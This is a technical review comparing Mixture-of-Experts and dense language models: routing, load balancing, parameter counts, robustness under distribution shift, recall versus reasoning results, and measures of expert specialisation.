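# Specialist and generalist capacity in Mixture-of-Experts and dense language models, and how each holds up under distribution shift

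## How Mixture-of-Experts and dense models differ, and the argument that specialists are fragile

Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. In a Mixture-of-Experts (MoE) transformer, some layers consist of many parallel sub-networks called experts. For each small piece of text, a learned function called the router selects only a few experts to run. A dense model uses all its parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for every piece of text.

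*The Evolution of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures in Large Language Models* (Li, 2026) traces the mixture-of-experts idea to a 1991 paper by Robert Jacobs and colleagues, who put a gating network in front of several small networks so that each could fit a different region of the data. All of those networks usually ran on every input, so adding experts increased computation in proportion. In 2017, Noam Shazeer and colleagues ran only the few highest-scoring experts, which allowed a model's size to grow much faster than its computation per input. Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, stores 1.04 trillion parameters and uses 32.6 billion of them at a time.

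A common objection is that this efficiency makes the model less reliable. On this view, the experts become narrow specialists. They overfit, meaning they learn peculiarities of their training examples that do not carry over to new text, and they fail when the wording or data change. A dense model, as a generalist, supposedly degrades less.

### The feed-forward layer and the MoE layer

A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. Each token enters the model as a vector, a list of $d$ numbers, and passes through a stack of blocks. A block has two parts. Self-attention mixes information between tokens, so that the vector for "bank" can take on something from "river" earlier in the sentence. The feed-forward layer then works on each token's vector separately: it multiplies the vector by a matrix that expands it to a greater width, applies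 a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies by another matrix that brings it back to $d$ numbers. If $h$ is the vector that enters the block, then, leaving out some rescaling steps,

$$u = \text{Attention}(h) + h, \qquad h' = \text{FFN}(u) + u.$$

An MoE model keeps the attention part and replaces the feed-forward layer, in some or all blocks, with $N$ experts and a router. Each expert $E_i$ is itself a feed-forward layer. The router holds one learned vector $w_i$ per expert and compares it with the token's vector $x$ to get a score, which a softmax function turns into a share of the total:

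$$s_i(x) = w_i \cdot x, \qquad p_i(x) = \frac{e^{s_i(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{s_j(x)}}.$$

The $k$ experts with the highest scores form the selected set $T(x)$. Only these run, and the layer's output is the weighted sum of what they compute:

$$y(x) = \sum_{i \in T(x)} g_i(x)\, E_i(x).$$

Models compute the weights $g_i$ in different ways. Suppose four experts have shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and $k$ is 2. Some models use 0.4 and 0.3 as the weights. Others rescale them to add up to one, which gives 0.57 and 0.43. Rescaling keeps the layer's output from shrinking when the router spreads its shares over many experts and the selected few hold only a small part of the total, according to *Mixture-of-Experts*, an explainer from the Vector Institute in Toronto (ElKady, Radwan and Raza, 2026). Some recent models also replace the softmax with a sigmoid, which scores each expert independently.

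The router selects experts separately for each token at each MoE layer, so two words in one sentence can go to different experts, as can the same word in two sentences. But as Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick point out in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (2026), the router is only a linear map, so tokens with similar vectors must receive similar scores. Tokens with dissimilar vectors may also receive similar scores.

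### Load balancing, fine-grained experts and shared experts

Without some restraint, routers tend to collapse onto a few experts. Those that do well early in training attract more tokens, improve further and attract more still, while the rest receive too few to learn much. Load balancing is any training device that spreads tokens more evenly. It also serves the hardware, because experts often sit on different processors and one overloaded expert can stall a whole layer. The usual device is a penalty added to the training loss (the measure of prediction error that training tries to reduce), which Teng, Li and Wen (2026), in *Distributionally Robust Mixture-of-Experts Training*, write in its common form as

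$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda N \sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i P_i.$$

Here $f_i$ is the fraction of tokens for which the router selects expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average weight it gives that expert. With four experts and one active, a perfectly even spread makes the sum times $N$ equal to 1, and sending every token to a single expert with full weight makes it 4. The coefficient $\lambda$ sets how much this imbalance counts in training relative to predicting text. A newer method replaces the penalty with an adjustable bias, which it adds to each expert's score before selection. After every training batch, it raises the bias of experts that received fewer tokens than average and lowers the bias of the others. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a combination of the two methods, with a penalty coefficient that its developers set relatively high to keep the load balanced on data unlike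 the pretraining data. With all these methods, as ElKady and colleagues note, some tokens go to experts that are not their best match. A later section discusses how this affects specialisation.

Early MoE language models had few, large experts, often 8 or 16 per layer. In *DeepSeekMoE*, which set out the Chinese company DeepSeek's design, Dai, Deng and colleagues (2024) objected that each such expert must hold many unrelated kinds of knowledge. They proposed fine-grained experts, made by splitting each expert into $m$ smaller ones and activating $m$ times as many. This keeps storage and computation the same but allows far more combinations of experts. Choosing 2 experts out of 16 allows 120 combinations, while splitting each expert into four and choosing 8 out of 64 allows about 4.4 billion.

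The same paper made wide use of shared experts, which process every token whatever the router decides. A shared expert can hold knowledge that all kinds of tokens need, such as basic grammar, which several routed experts might otherwise each learn separately. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025), the report on the Ling models, adds that without a shared expert, small experts in particular may use their limited capacity for general ability at the expense of specialised ability. Not all models use shared experts. Qwen3-235B-A22B, an Alibaba model with 128 fine-grained experts per layer, has none, and neither does Beam.

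### Counting parameters

A model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores, and its active parameters are the ones it uses for one token. Suppose 64 experts, each a quarter as wide, replace a dense feed-forward layer, and 4 of them run for each token. Together the experts hold 64 × ¼ = 16 times the dense layer's parameters, but each token uses only as many as the dense layer has (4 × ¼ = 1). For a model with vectors of 2,048 numbers and a feed-forward width of 8,192, the parameter counts for one block, in millions, are as follows.

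| | Dense block | MoE block, total | MoE block, active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 16.8 | 16.8 | 16.8 |
| Feed-forward layer or experts | 33.6 | 536.9 | 33.6 |
| Router | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Sum | 50.3 | 553.8 | 50.5 |

The router adds well under one per cent to the computation. The block as a whole grows only elevenfold, because the attention parameters are not multiplied along with the experts. A whole model grows by less again, since it also stores a vector for every entry in its vocabulary. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, trained small models with the same arrangement of experts, and one with 80 million active parameters had 244 million in total, about three times as many. The ratio of total to active parameters is called sparsity. Jha and colleagues compute it over the experts alone, which gives 16 here, so a quoted sparsity depends on which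 parameters are counted. For Kimi K2 as a whole, the ratio is about 32.

A claim that an MoE model beats or loses to a dense one therefore means little unless it specifies what the two have in common. *Equifinality in Mixture of Experts* (Ternovtsii and Bilak, 2026) gives a small example using perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts text, where lower is better. The best run of one MoE design reached 33.93. A dense model with the same computation per token did slightly worse, at 34.49. A dense model with the same total parameters did much better, at 29.36, but used about 93 times as much feed-forward computation. Even the MoE model's narrow win over the first dense model is uncertain, because other runs and variants of the MoE design ranged up to 34.72, and that dense model had a feed-forward layer only 12 units wide, too narrow for practical use.

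Even when MoE and dense models have the same number of active parameters, which does better can depend on how much they are trained. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million training tokens but better after 4 billion. The smaller amount follows a standard rule of about 20 tokens per parameter.

When an MoE model and a dense model are matched on total size and training compute, the MoE model needs more training tokens because it spends less computation on each one. If it needs a fifth of the computation per token, it goes through about five times as many tokens. Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, held total parameters, compute and unique data equal by letting the MoE model train on the same text repeatedly. They found that a carefully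 designed MoE model with roughly a fifth of its parameters active could outperform a dense one. They counted total parameters because all the experts occupy memory whether or not they run. Someone with limited memory and someone with limited computation may reasonably draw different conclusions from the same pair of models.

### Four kinds of distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is later used on. *A Survey on Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Neural NLP Models* (2023) distinguishes changes in the inputs from changes in how often each correct answer, or label, occurs. Changes in the inputs matter most to the argument that specialists are fragile.

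The text may come from a new domain, with a different subject or source. For example, a model trained to judge product reviews may have to judge airline reviews. Or the content may stay the same while the style changes, as when a medical question is written in slang, or is multiple-choice when the training questions were open-ended. Researchers often don't distinguish between the two. Calderon, Porat and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Robustness of NLP Models to Domain Shifts*, observe that "domain" in NLP can cover topic, style, genre, register and medium, and has no settled definition. The distinction matters here because a router could respond to subject matter but not phrasing, or the reverse.

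Corrupted input, such as typing errors, missing words or scrambled word order, is another kind of shift. Experimenters like it because they can produce it at will and control the amount, but it may be a poor guide to shifts that arise naturally. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 image classifiers and found that robustness to artificial distortions was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural differences in photographs. Calderon and colleagues reached a related conclusion about text, that test sets built to be hard tend to exaggerate how badly models cope with ordinary changes of domain.

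Finally, the training data may change while the test stays the same. A developer may filter the web text more strictly, fine-tune the model (train it further) on a narrow collection, or run short of text and repeat it. Jha and colleagues measure repetition by the repetition rate, the total number of training tokens divided by the number of unique ones, so 1.6 billion tokens drawn from 0.2 billion unique ones give a rate of 8. These changes are shifts in a looser sense than the others, since the model may never encounter an unfamiliar kind of text. They are relevant here because the claim that specialists overfit is about how training data affects them.

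It is often hard to establish that a large language model is facing a distribution shift. Medical questions, for example, are not a shift for a model trained on a great deal of medical text. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (2022), a review of the field, found a growing number of studies that claim to test generalisation without examining how the test data relate to the training data. According to the review, the main cause is probably the spread of huge training collections, many of them not public.

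### Two senses of robustness

"More robust" can mean that a model performs better on shifted data, or that it loses less accuracy between familiar and shifted data, a loss called the robustness gap. Suppose an MoE model answers 84% of familiar questions correctly and 72% of reworded ones, while a dense model answers 75% and 68%. The MoE model is the better choice for reworded questions, where it is ahead by 4 points. But its gap is 12 points and the dense model's is 7, so the dense model is more robust in the second sense. Taori and colleagues give a similar example, in which one model falls from 90% to 76% and another from 80% to 75%. They call the second model more robust even though it does slightly worse on the shifted test.

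The gap has weaknesses as a measure. A model that guesses at random has no gap, and a better model has further to fall. Taori and colleagues therefore also ask how a model compares with others of the same ordinary accuracy. If $\beta(a)$ is the accuracy on shifted data that one would expect from a model with accuracy $a$ on familiar data, they define effective robustness as

$$\rho = a_{\text{shifted}} - \beta(a_{\text{familiar}}).$$

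If models that score 84% on familiar questions usually score 74% on the reworded ones, the hypothetical MoE model scores 2 points lower than expected.

A gap can also arise because the new test is harder. Calderon and colleagues imagine a model that scores 90 on its own domain and 75 on another. If it had been trained on the other domain, it might have scored only 80 on it, in which case 10 of the 15 points lost come from the difficulty of the material. They call the 15-point difference the source drop, which is another name for the robustness gap, and the 5-point difference between 80 and 75 the target drop. The target drop is a cleaner measure of failure to transfer, but it requires a second model trained on the new domain, which usually isn't available for large language models.

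### The argument in four premises

The case against specialists can be laid out as follows.

1. Each expert comes to serve one domain or style.
2. An expert receives only its share of the training data, and so overfits that share.
3. Reworded or unfamiliar input reaches experts that are unfit for it.
4. A dense model avoids these faults, and so loses less under distribution shift.

The first premise closely resembles what *RouterInterp* (Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026) calls the "domain specialisation hypothesis", that MoE models work well because different experts handle different domains, such as medical text, mathematical reasoning or translation between Romance languages. The paper argues for a rival account, but the word "expert" suggests this one. Designers have also hoped for something similar. Dai and colleagues wanted each expert to acquire focused knowledge that does not overlap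 with that of the others.

The second premise is that each expert learns from less data than a dense layer does. With 64 experts, 4 of them active for each token and the load perfectly even, each expert processes one token in sixteen. In a training run of 1.6 billion tokens, that is 100 million per expert, whereas a dense layer would process all 1.6 billion. Xie, Huang and colleagues argue in *MoEC* (2022), a study of translation and language-understanding models, that as the number of experts grows, each receives fewer and less varied tokens, too few for the growing number of parameters. Jha and colleagues add that routing settles early in training, so each expert keeps learning from much the same small subset of tokens. This premise doesn't depend on the first, because experts that received a random sixteenth of the tokens, with no common theme, would still have less to learn from.

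The third premise concerns misrouting, which means sending a token to experts that serve it worse than others available in the layer. For example, if a router has learned to send legal text to certain experts by its formal vocabulary, it might send a tenant's question about eviction, typed in slang, to experts that have mostly processed casual chat. Lyu, Murakami and colleagues (2026), in *Routing by Analogy*, attribute the problem to the router, which normally stays fixed after training and has to extrapolate when the input is unlike anything in its training data. Teng and colleagues look at the experts. Those that the router seldom favours for a given kind of token get weaker training on it, so an occasional misrouting does more harm than it should. Standard training does little to prevent this because, as Yoon, Wang and colleagues explain in *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026), the prediction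 loss depends only on the route each token actually took, and not on any better route the router passed over. The premise does require the experts to differ in what they can do, since misrouting between interchangeable experts would do no harm.

The fourth premise is the only comparative one, and it does not follow from the other three. The idea behind it is that all of a dense model's feed-forward parameters learn from every token, and that no router stands between the input and what the model has learned. The claim that a dense model "loses less" is about the robustness gap, so the premise could be true even if an MoE model scored higher on every shifted test. The premise also needs to specify which dense model is being compared. Li and colleagues report the common intuition that a dense model with the same total parameters should do better because it uses its whole capacity, but such a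 model also uses far more computation on each token. A dense model with the same active parameters has fewer total parameters than the MoE model, so in that comparison the premise implies that the MoE model's extra parameters make it more fragile.

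## What additional experts add: stored knowledge and reasoning ability

Adding experts to an MoE model while keeping its active parameters fixed lets it store more but doesn't increase the computation for each token. How much this improves the model depends on the task. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) argued that extra experts improve a model's recall of facts much more than its reasoning. They supported this with theorems, two artificial tasks and a set of pretrained models. Later studies mostly agree about recall, but their results on reasoning vary with the amount of training data and with what the compared models have in common.

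### A problem that more experts cannot solve

The main theorem concerns a simple problem about a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) joining some of them. The problem is to decide, from a list of edges, whether there is a path of exactly two steps from a start vertex to an end vertex. This requires checking whether the two vertices share a neighbour.

Jelassi and colleagues consider a transformer with one layer that must answer immediately after reading the list. Attention collects information from the list into a vector at the last token, and the feed-forward part computes the answer from that vector alone.

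1. Suppose two people each hold one of the lists of neighbours. To find out whether the lists overlap, they must in the worst case exchange a number of bits proportional to the number of vertices, $|V|$. This is a standard result in communication complexity, the study of how much information people must exchange to compute something together.
2. A model with $H$ attention heads of width $m$ passes on $mH$ numbers. If the input has $N$ tokens and each number has about $\log N$ bits of precision, that makes roughly $mH \log N$ bits.
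3. The model can therefore be right about every graph only if $mH$ is at least proportional to $|V| / \log N$.
4. The argument places no limit on what the model computes after attention. A router with any number of experts is just another function of the same vector, and cannot recover information that the vector lacks.

The bound applies equally to a dense model of the same width. The two architectures differ in what width costs them. A dense model of width $|V|$ with a single head can solve the problem. An MoE model of that width could solve it too, but would need far more parameters in total. A dense layer of width $m_d$ has on the order of $m_d^2$ parameters, and an MoE layer with $K$ experts has on the order of $K m_s^2$, so models of equal total size satisfy

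$$m_s = \frac{m_d}{\sqrt{K}}.$$

With 64 experts, the MoE model is an eighth as wide as a dense model with the same total parameters. Once $K$ grows beyond about $(\log N)^2$, the MoE model is too narrow to solve the problem, while the dense model still solves it.

A companion result shows that MoE models can memorise with fewer active parameters than dense models. Suppose a model must memorise an arbitrary yes-or-no label for each of $n$ random sequences. There are $2^n$ ways to assign the labels, so any model needs roughly $n$ parameters, up to a constant factor, to be able to store any assignment. A dense model uses all of those parameters on every sequence, whereas the router in an MoE model can divide the sequences among the experts so that each stores only its share. With the best number of experts, the active parameters grow only as $\sqrt{nm}$, where $m$ is the width. For a million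 sequences and a width of 100, that is 10,000 active parameters instead of a million, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors.

### Recall and reasoning in trained models

Jelassi and colleagues then trained models to memorise phone books of made-up names and numbers, with 100,000 to 3 million entries. They recorded the largest book each model could recall with at least 90% accuracy. Its size depended on the model's total parameters, however few were active. One MoE model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many. When they trained models to find the shortest path between two vertices in a 50-vertex graph, more experts gave little consistent improvement, and accuracy followed active parameters instead.

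The pretrained models had up to 2.1 billion parameters and were trained on about 65 billion tokens of either general or mathematical text. Most of the MoE models had 8 to 64 experts per layer, with two active. MoE models scored about as well as dense models with the same total number of parameters on world-knowledge benchmarks such as TriviaQA, but lower on commonsense and mathematics benchmarks.

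That comparison favours the dense models, which did far more computation on each token. Jelassi and colleagues also compared models with the same perplexity. On this basis MoE models were better at world knowledge and about equal at reasoning. Their weakness in reasoning was therefore no greater than one would expect from how well they predicted text, and their recall was better than expected. (They also showed a larger gap between mathematics problems from their training data and new ones, which bears on the later discussion of overfitting.)

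### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem about graphs covers one-layer models that must answer immediately. Models used in practice have many layers and can write out intermediate steps before answering, a technique called chain of thought.

Chen, Peng and Wu (2024), in *Theoretical limitations of multi-layer Transformer*, proved a related bound for deeper models. The task is to apply $L$ functions in sequence, each to the previous result, such as looking up a person's employer, then the employer's city, then the city's mayor. A model with $L$ layers must become much wider as the input gets longer, but adding one more layer makes the task easy. The proof allows any local computation between attention layers, so it should hold for both MoE and dense models.

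However, it has little to do with models of practical size. The task is impossible for $L$ layers when

$$Hdp \le n^{2^{-4L}},$$

where $d$ is the width of each head, $p$ is the precision in bits and $n$ is the input length. For two layers and an input of a million tokens, the right-hand side is about 1.06. Any working model exceeds that many times over.

Depth also changes what experts can contribute. According to *On the Expressive Power of Mixture-of-Experts for Structured Complex Tasks* (2025), a network with $E$ experts per layer and a depth proportional to $L$ can represent functions with $E^L$ distinct pieces. With 64 experts and $L = 2$, that is 4,096 pieces. Depth helps most on problems that break down into simpler parts, a structure that a single layer of experts may not be able to exploit.

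Both Mixture-of-Experts and dense models have some limits that remain at any fixed depth. *Let Me Think!* (2025) explains that a transformer of fixed depth probably cannot decide whether a path of any length connects two vertices if it has to answer directly. This result depends on a widely held but unproved conjecture about computation.

The theorem is much weaker when the model can write out intermediate steps. In the two-step path problem, a narrow model could in principle list the start vertex's neighbours one at a time and check each against the end vertex, so no single vector would have to hold the whole list. For applying functions in sequence, Chen, Peng and Wu show that one layer is enough if the model writes out $L$ steps. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) found that the model gains little if the number of steps grows only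 with the logarithm of the input length, but that transformers can solve every problem an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time if the number of steps can grow as any polynomial of the input length.

The theorem therefore shows only that extra experts cannot replace width when a shallow model has to answer in a single pass. All these results also concern what some setting of the parameters could compute. Training may not find that setting, so it takes experiments to learn whether more experts improve reasoning in practice.

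### Equal active parameters

*Slicing and Dicing* covers more than 2,000 training runs of models with up to 6.6 billion total parameters. With active parameters held equal, prediction loss kept falling as total parameters grew, even when the experts together held 128 times as many parameters as were active. Dividing a dense feed-forward layer into smaller pieces that all stayed active raised the loss, so the gain seems to come from the additional parameters rather than the division.

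Liew, Shinzato and Dong (2026), in *Towards Principled Design of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models under Memory and Inference Constraints*, estimated the size of the gain. They trained models with 30 million to 3 billion parameters on a fixed number of tokens and obtained

$$\text{loss} \propto N_{\text{total}}^{-0.052}\, s^{0.018}\, n_{\text{exp}}^{0.005},$$

where $N_{\text{total}}$ is the number of total parameters, $n_{\text{exp}}$ the number of experts per layer, and $s$ that number divided by the number of active experts. If doubling the experts roughly doubles the total parameters, the formula gives a loss about 2% lower. Doubling the size of the whole model with the same number of experts lowers it by about 3.5%, but also doubles the computation per token.

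A lower loss does not always bring better reasoning. Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks*, trained MoE models with 8 to 256 experts per layer, 2 to 16 of them active, on 125 billion tokens. As they added experts without changing the number of active parameters, the loss fell and scores improved on TriviaQA and on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can choose the most plausible continuation of a passage. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, scores could rise and then fall. The best results came at about 20 training tokens per total parameter, or roughly 6 billion parameters for this amount of text. Sparser models did better at mathematics when few parameters were active, but denser models did better when many were. Programming tests showed the same pattern.

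Nakamura and colleagues offer two explanations. Reasoning seems to need more computation per token, because models with more active experts scored higher even at the same training loss. Also, when a fixed amount of text is spread over more experts, each may receive too little to learn from. This possible shortage of text is the second premise of the argument that specialists are fragile.

Reinforcement learning on mathematics problems after pretraining raised scores, as did taking the most common answer from 128 attempts, but the sparsest models still did worse than moderately sparse ones. Removing GSM8K problems and close imitations from the pretraining data did not eliminate this decline either, although reinforcement learning then changed the pattern somewhat.

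This result is stronger than that of Jelassi and colleagues, who found that reasoning levelled off as they added experts. But it comes from models trained on limited text, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that more data might move the best design towards greater sparsity. The two groups also distinguish recall from reasoning differently. Jelassi and colleagues count HellaSwag as commonsense reasoning, while Nakamura and colleagues count it as memorisation.

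### Equal training compute

Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts*, compared models from Meta at equal training compute and found that reasoning improved along with everything else as they added experts. MoE models with 0.3 billion active parameters and at least eight times as many experts as they activated outscored a dense model with 1 billion parameters, both on the average of 14 benchmarks and on GSM8K and BBH (a collection of difficult tasks), the two that the study classes as reasoning.

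The amount of data may explain why this result differs from Nakamura and colleagues'. The smaller models in this comparison processed about 280 billion tokens, by the standard estimate of six operations per active parameter per token. For a model with 1.3 billion total parameters, that is more than 200 tokens per parameter, about ten times the ratio at which mathematics scores peaked in the earlier study.

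The same paper includes a test of what storage and computation each contribute. A looped model sends each token through its middle layers several times, which adds computation but no parameters. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi trained a looped MoE model with 1.3 billion total parameters and an ordinary MoE model with 2.9 billion, using equal compute. On the reasoning benchmarks BBH and GSM8K, the looped model with four passes scored 31.5 and 41.5, against 29.8 and 42.9 for the larger model. On TriviaQA, which tests recall, it scored 27.1 against 39.8. Repeated computation made up for missing parameters in reasoning but not in recall. However, the looped model had trained on about half as many tokens, which may account for some of the missing knowledge.

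### Equal size, compute and data

Li and colleagues also equalised total parameters, which makes their comparison a harder test for an MoE model. The advantage they reported for the MoE model, which held even with reused text, was a small improvement in text prediction. In models with 2 billion parameters, it was 0.0064 bits per character when the MoE model trained on 4.6 times as much fresh text as the dense model.

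Li and colleagues compared models with 7 billion parameters on benchmarks. The dense model had almost twice the training compute, so the comparison was no longer strictly equal. Some of the scores before fine-tuning follow.

| Benchmark | Dense, 1.9 times the compute | MoE, fresh text | MoE, repeated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 31.3 | 32.9 | 24.6 |
| BBH (mixed reasoning) | 58.0 | 60.0 | 56.1 |
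| MUSR (reasoning about stories) | 36.0 | 35.6 | 48.9 |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 13.3 | 15.5 | 11.2 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 22.6 | 21.3 | 22.0 |

With fresh text, the MoE model did slightly better than the dense one on knowledge and mathematics despite using less compute. With repeated text, it dropped to the level of random guessing on MMLU's four-option questions and fell behind on GSM8K. Its lead on MUSR was large, but most other scores were low and the differences small. After instruction tuning, the MoE model trained on repeated text did better on average than the other two.

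*Mixture of Parrots* reported that MoE models were worse at mathematics than dense models of equal total size. Its results differ from these because the two studies allotted training tokens differently. Jelassi and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same number of tokens, so the dense models used more compute. Li and colleagues trained the MoE model on more tokens to make up for its lower compute per token.

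Concerns about weaker reasoning have not stopped developers of large models from using experts. Chen, Goyal and Krishnamoorthi describe MoE as widely adopted in frontier models by September 2026, and their examples include DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3, which are open-weight models (anyone can download their parameters). Kimi K2 is another example. These models show that developers find the design practical at scale, but not whether a dense model would reason better. Testing that would require a dense model trained on the same data with comparable resources.

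### Specialist and generalist capacity

Here, specialist capacity means what a model can store across all its experts, though each token uses only some of them. Generalist capacity means what every token can use, including the width of the vectors, the number of layers, attention, and the amount of computation in the active experts. Adding experts without changing the number of active parameters increases only specialist capacity. This reliably improves recall, and it can improve reasoning if there is enough training text for the added parameters. A dense model has no specialist capacity in this sense, because every token uses the whole model.

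This definition does not require an expert to serve a particular domain or style. In Jelassi and colleagues' proof about memorisation, the router assigns random sequences to experts according to whether a few numbers in a vector are positive or negative. This divides the work efficiently even though no expert covers a particular subject.

The right dense model to compare with an MoE model depends on whether computation or memory is the main constraint. If it is computation per generated token, the dense model should have as many parameters as the MoE model has active. MoE models usually predict text better than dense models of that size and are clearly better at recall, though having too many experts for the available training text can harm their reasoning. If memory is the main constraint, the two models should have the same total number of parameters. The MoE model can then match the dense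 model in recall, but is likely to need more training tokens to match it in reasoning.

A developer with a fixed training budget should compare models at equal training compute and consider how much unique text is available. Jha and colleagues found that MoE models lost their advantage over dense ones when the training text was repeated 32 times.

Comparing models that perform equally well on familiar data helps test whether a dense model loses less performance under distribution shift. Jelassi and colleagues came close to this by comparing models at equal perplexity, but they used standard benchmarks and did not measure how much performance fell on unfamiliar text.

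## What it means for an expert to be specialised

An expert can be specialised in which tokens it receives or in what it computes from them. Routing specialisation is the degree to which an expert receives one kind of token more often than chance. Functional specialisation is the degree to which it computes something that the other experts in its layer do not. Either can occur without the other. A router may send medical and legal text to different experts that have learned the same function, or spread all text evenly over experts that compute different functions.

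### Counting where tokens go

*OLMoE* (2024), the report on an open model with 64 experts per layer and 8 active, defines the domain specialisation of expert $E_i$ as

$$\text{share}(E_i, D) = \frac{N_{i,D}}{N_D},$$

where $N_D$ is the number of tokens from domain $D$ and $N_{i,D}$ is the number of those for which the router selects $E_i$. This is the share of a domain's tokens that the expert receives. By chance it would be 8/64, or 12.5%. Since every token goes to eight experts, several experts can each receive all of a domain.

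Vocabulary specialisation replaces the domain with a single vocabulary entry $x$, giving $N_{i,x}/N_x$. The entry can be either the token the expert is processing or the next one, so an expert might receive every "New", or every token that comes just before "York".

If an expert receives no tokens from a domain, removing it cannot affect the model on that domain. But an expert may receive every medical token and still contribute little to the model's output for any of them.

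One can also ask what share of an expert's own tokens comes from the domain, as *Expert Divergence Learning for MoE-based Language Models* (2026) does. Dividing that by the domain's share of the corpus gives the enrichment:

$$\text{enrichment}(E_i, D) = \frac{P(D \mid E_i)}{P(D)} = \frac{P(E_i \mid D)}{P(E_i)}.$$

A value of 1 means the expert receives tokens from the domain exactly as often as chance would predict. The second form, equal to the first by Bayes' rule, compares the expert's share of the domain's tokens with its share of all tokens.

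Suppose that medical text makes up 10% of a corpus of a million tokens and 20% of the tokens one expert receives. The expert is then enriched twofold for medicine. If 8 of 64 experts are active for each token and the load is even, it processes 125,000 tokens, of which 25,000 are medical. The other 80% of its tokens are not medical, and 75,000 medical tokens never reach it. Even if the router sent it all 100,000 medical tokens, an even load would still require 25,000 tokens from other domains, which limits its enrichment to eightfold.

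Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, apply the same kind of ratio to neurons, the internal units of an expert. They find the neurons that contribute most to the model's processing of each domain and keep those that stand out for only one domain. They then compare each domain's share of these neurons within an expert with its share across the layer. A domain's enrichment therefore reflects which neurons are active inside the expert as well as which tokens reach it. They point out that no expert can be enriched for every domain, so heavy use alone does not make an expert appear specialised.

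Mutual information summarises a whole layer in one number:

$$I(E; D) = \sum_{i} \sum_{D} P(E_i, D)\, \log_2 \frac{P(E_i, D)}{P(E_i)\,P(D)}.$$

Mutual information measures, in bits, how much knowing which expert received a token reduces uncertainty about the token's domain. *Improving Expert Specialization in Mixture of Experts* (2023) computes it from a table of how often the router selects each expert for each class of input. It is zero if every expert receives the same mixture of domains, and highest if each expert serves only one domain. If medical text made up 20% of the tokens sent to half the experts in a layer, and the other half received none, the mutual information between expert and domain (medical or non-medical) would be 0.11 bits out of a possible 0.47.

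To score a single expert, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, use the Jensen-Shannon divergence. If $P_i$ is the mixture of tokens that an expert receives, $Q$ the average mixture for its layer and $M$ the midpoint of the two, the score is

$$S_i = \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(P_i \parallel M) + \tfrac{1}{2} D_{\text{KL}}(Q \parallel M),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far one distribution departs from another. A score of 0 means that the expert receives the layer's average mixture, and 1 means that it has nothing in common with that average. The twofold-enriched medical expert scores only about 0.014. Herbst and colleagues subtract the score that random sampling would produce, since an expert that has processed few tokens can deviate by luck. They also avoid human labels such as "medicine", instead grouping the model's vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters.

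### Measuring what an expert does

The same formula can be applied to the tokens that an expert's output makes more likely. Herbst and colleagues describe an expert in the last layer of OLMoE that scores 0.065 for the tokens it receives and 0.349 for those it promotes, which are mostly closing brackets in LaTeX. Routing counts alone would not have revealed this pattern. However, the method is unreliable in early layers, where an expert's output is still far from a prediction of the next token.

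Knockout cost measures how much the model's predictions depend on an expert. It is the rise in loss when the expert's output is set to zero:

$$K_i(D) = \frac{1}{N_D} \sum_{t \in D} \left( L_t^{(-i)} - L_t \right), \qquad L_t = -\log p(\text{correct next token}).$$

Here $L_t^{(-i)}$ is the loss at token $t$ without expert $i$. With natural logarithms, an increase of 0.2 in the mean loss lowers the geometric mean probability of the correct token by about 18%. The difference is negative if removing the expert lowers the loss.

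Jha and colleagues average this cost over general held-out text, which is suitable for measuring how much a model depends on its individual experts but doesn't show what they specialise in. If removing an expert raises the loss by 0.2 on code and not at all on anything else, and code is 5% of the test text, the average cost is 0.01. An expert that costs 0.01 on every kind of text would have the same average. A large cost doesn't imply specialisation either. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (2025) describes one expert that contributed strongly in every domain tested. Detecting a domain specialist requires measuring the cost separately for each domain.

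*Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026) reports that removing one expert reduced the probability of "brain" as the next word from 15.6% to 3.9% in a single prompt, "The patient was diagnosed with a serious". This shows that the expert affects a medical prediction, which a routing count could not establish, but not that the expert specialises in medicine. Lasy and colleagues similarly argue that several studies linking experts to a particular task, language or behaviour show that an expert takes part in it, but that the expert may also do many other things.

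A knockout also doesn't show whether another expert could have done the same work. A substitution test checks this by having a different expert process the tokens. If the loss on those tokens stays the same, the two experts are interchangeable for them, even if removing either one would raise the loss sharply. *Improving Parameter Utilization by Sharing Neural Experts Across Layers in Transformers* (2026) used a version of this test across layers, replacing experts in deep layers with the early-layer experts whose outputs were most similar. This did much less harm than random replacement.

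### Why different weights prove little

Two experts can have very different weights and compute exactly the same function, so comparing their weights directly can be misleading. Each expert has hundreds or thousands of neurons, and their order is arbitrary. Shuffling an expert's neurons, along with each one's incoming and outgoing weights, would leave its output unchanged, even though a number-by-number comparison with the original would show little resemblance.

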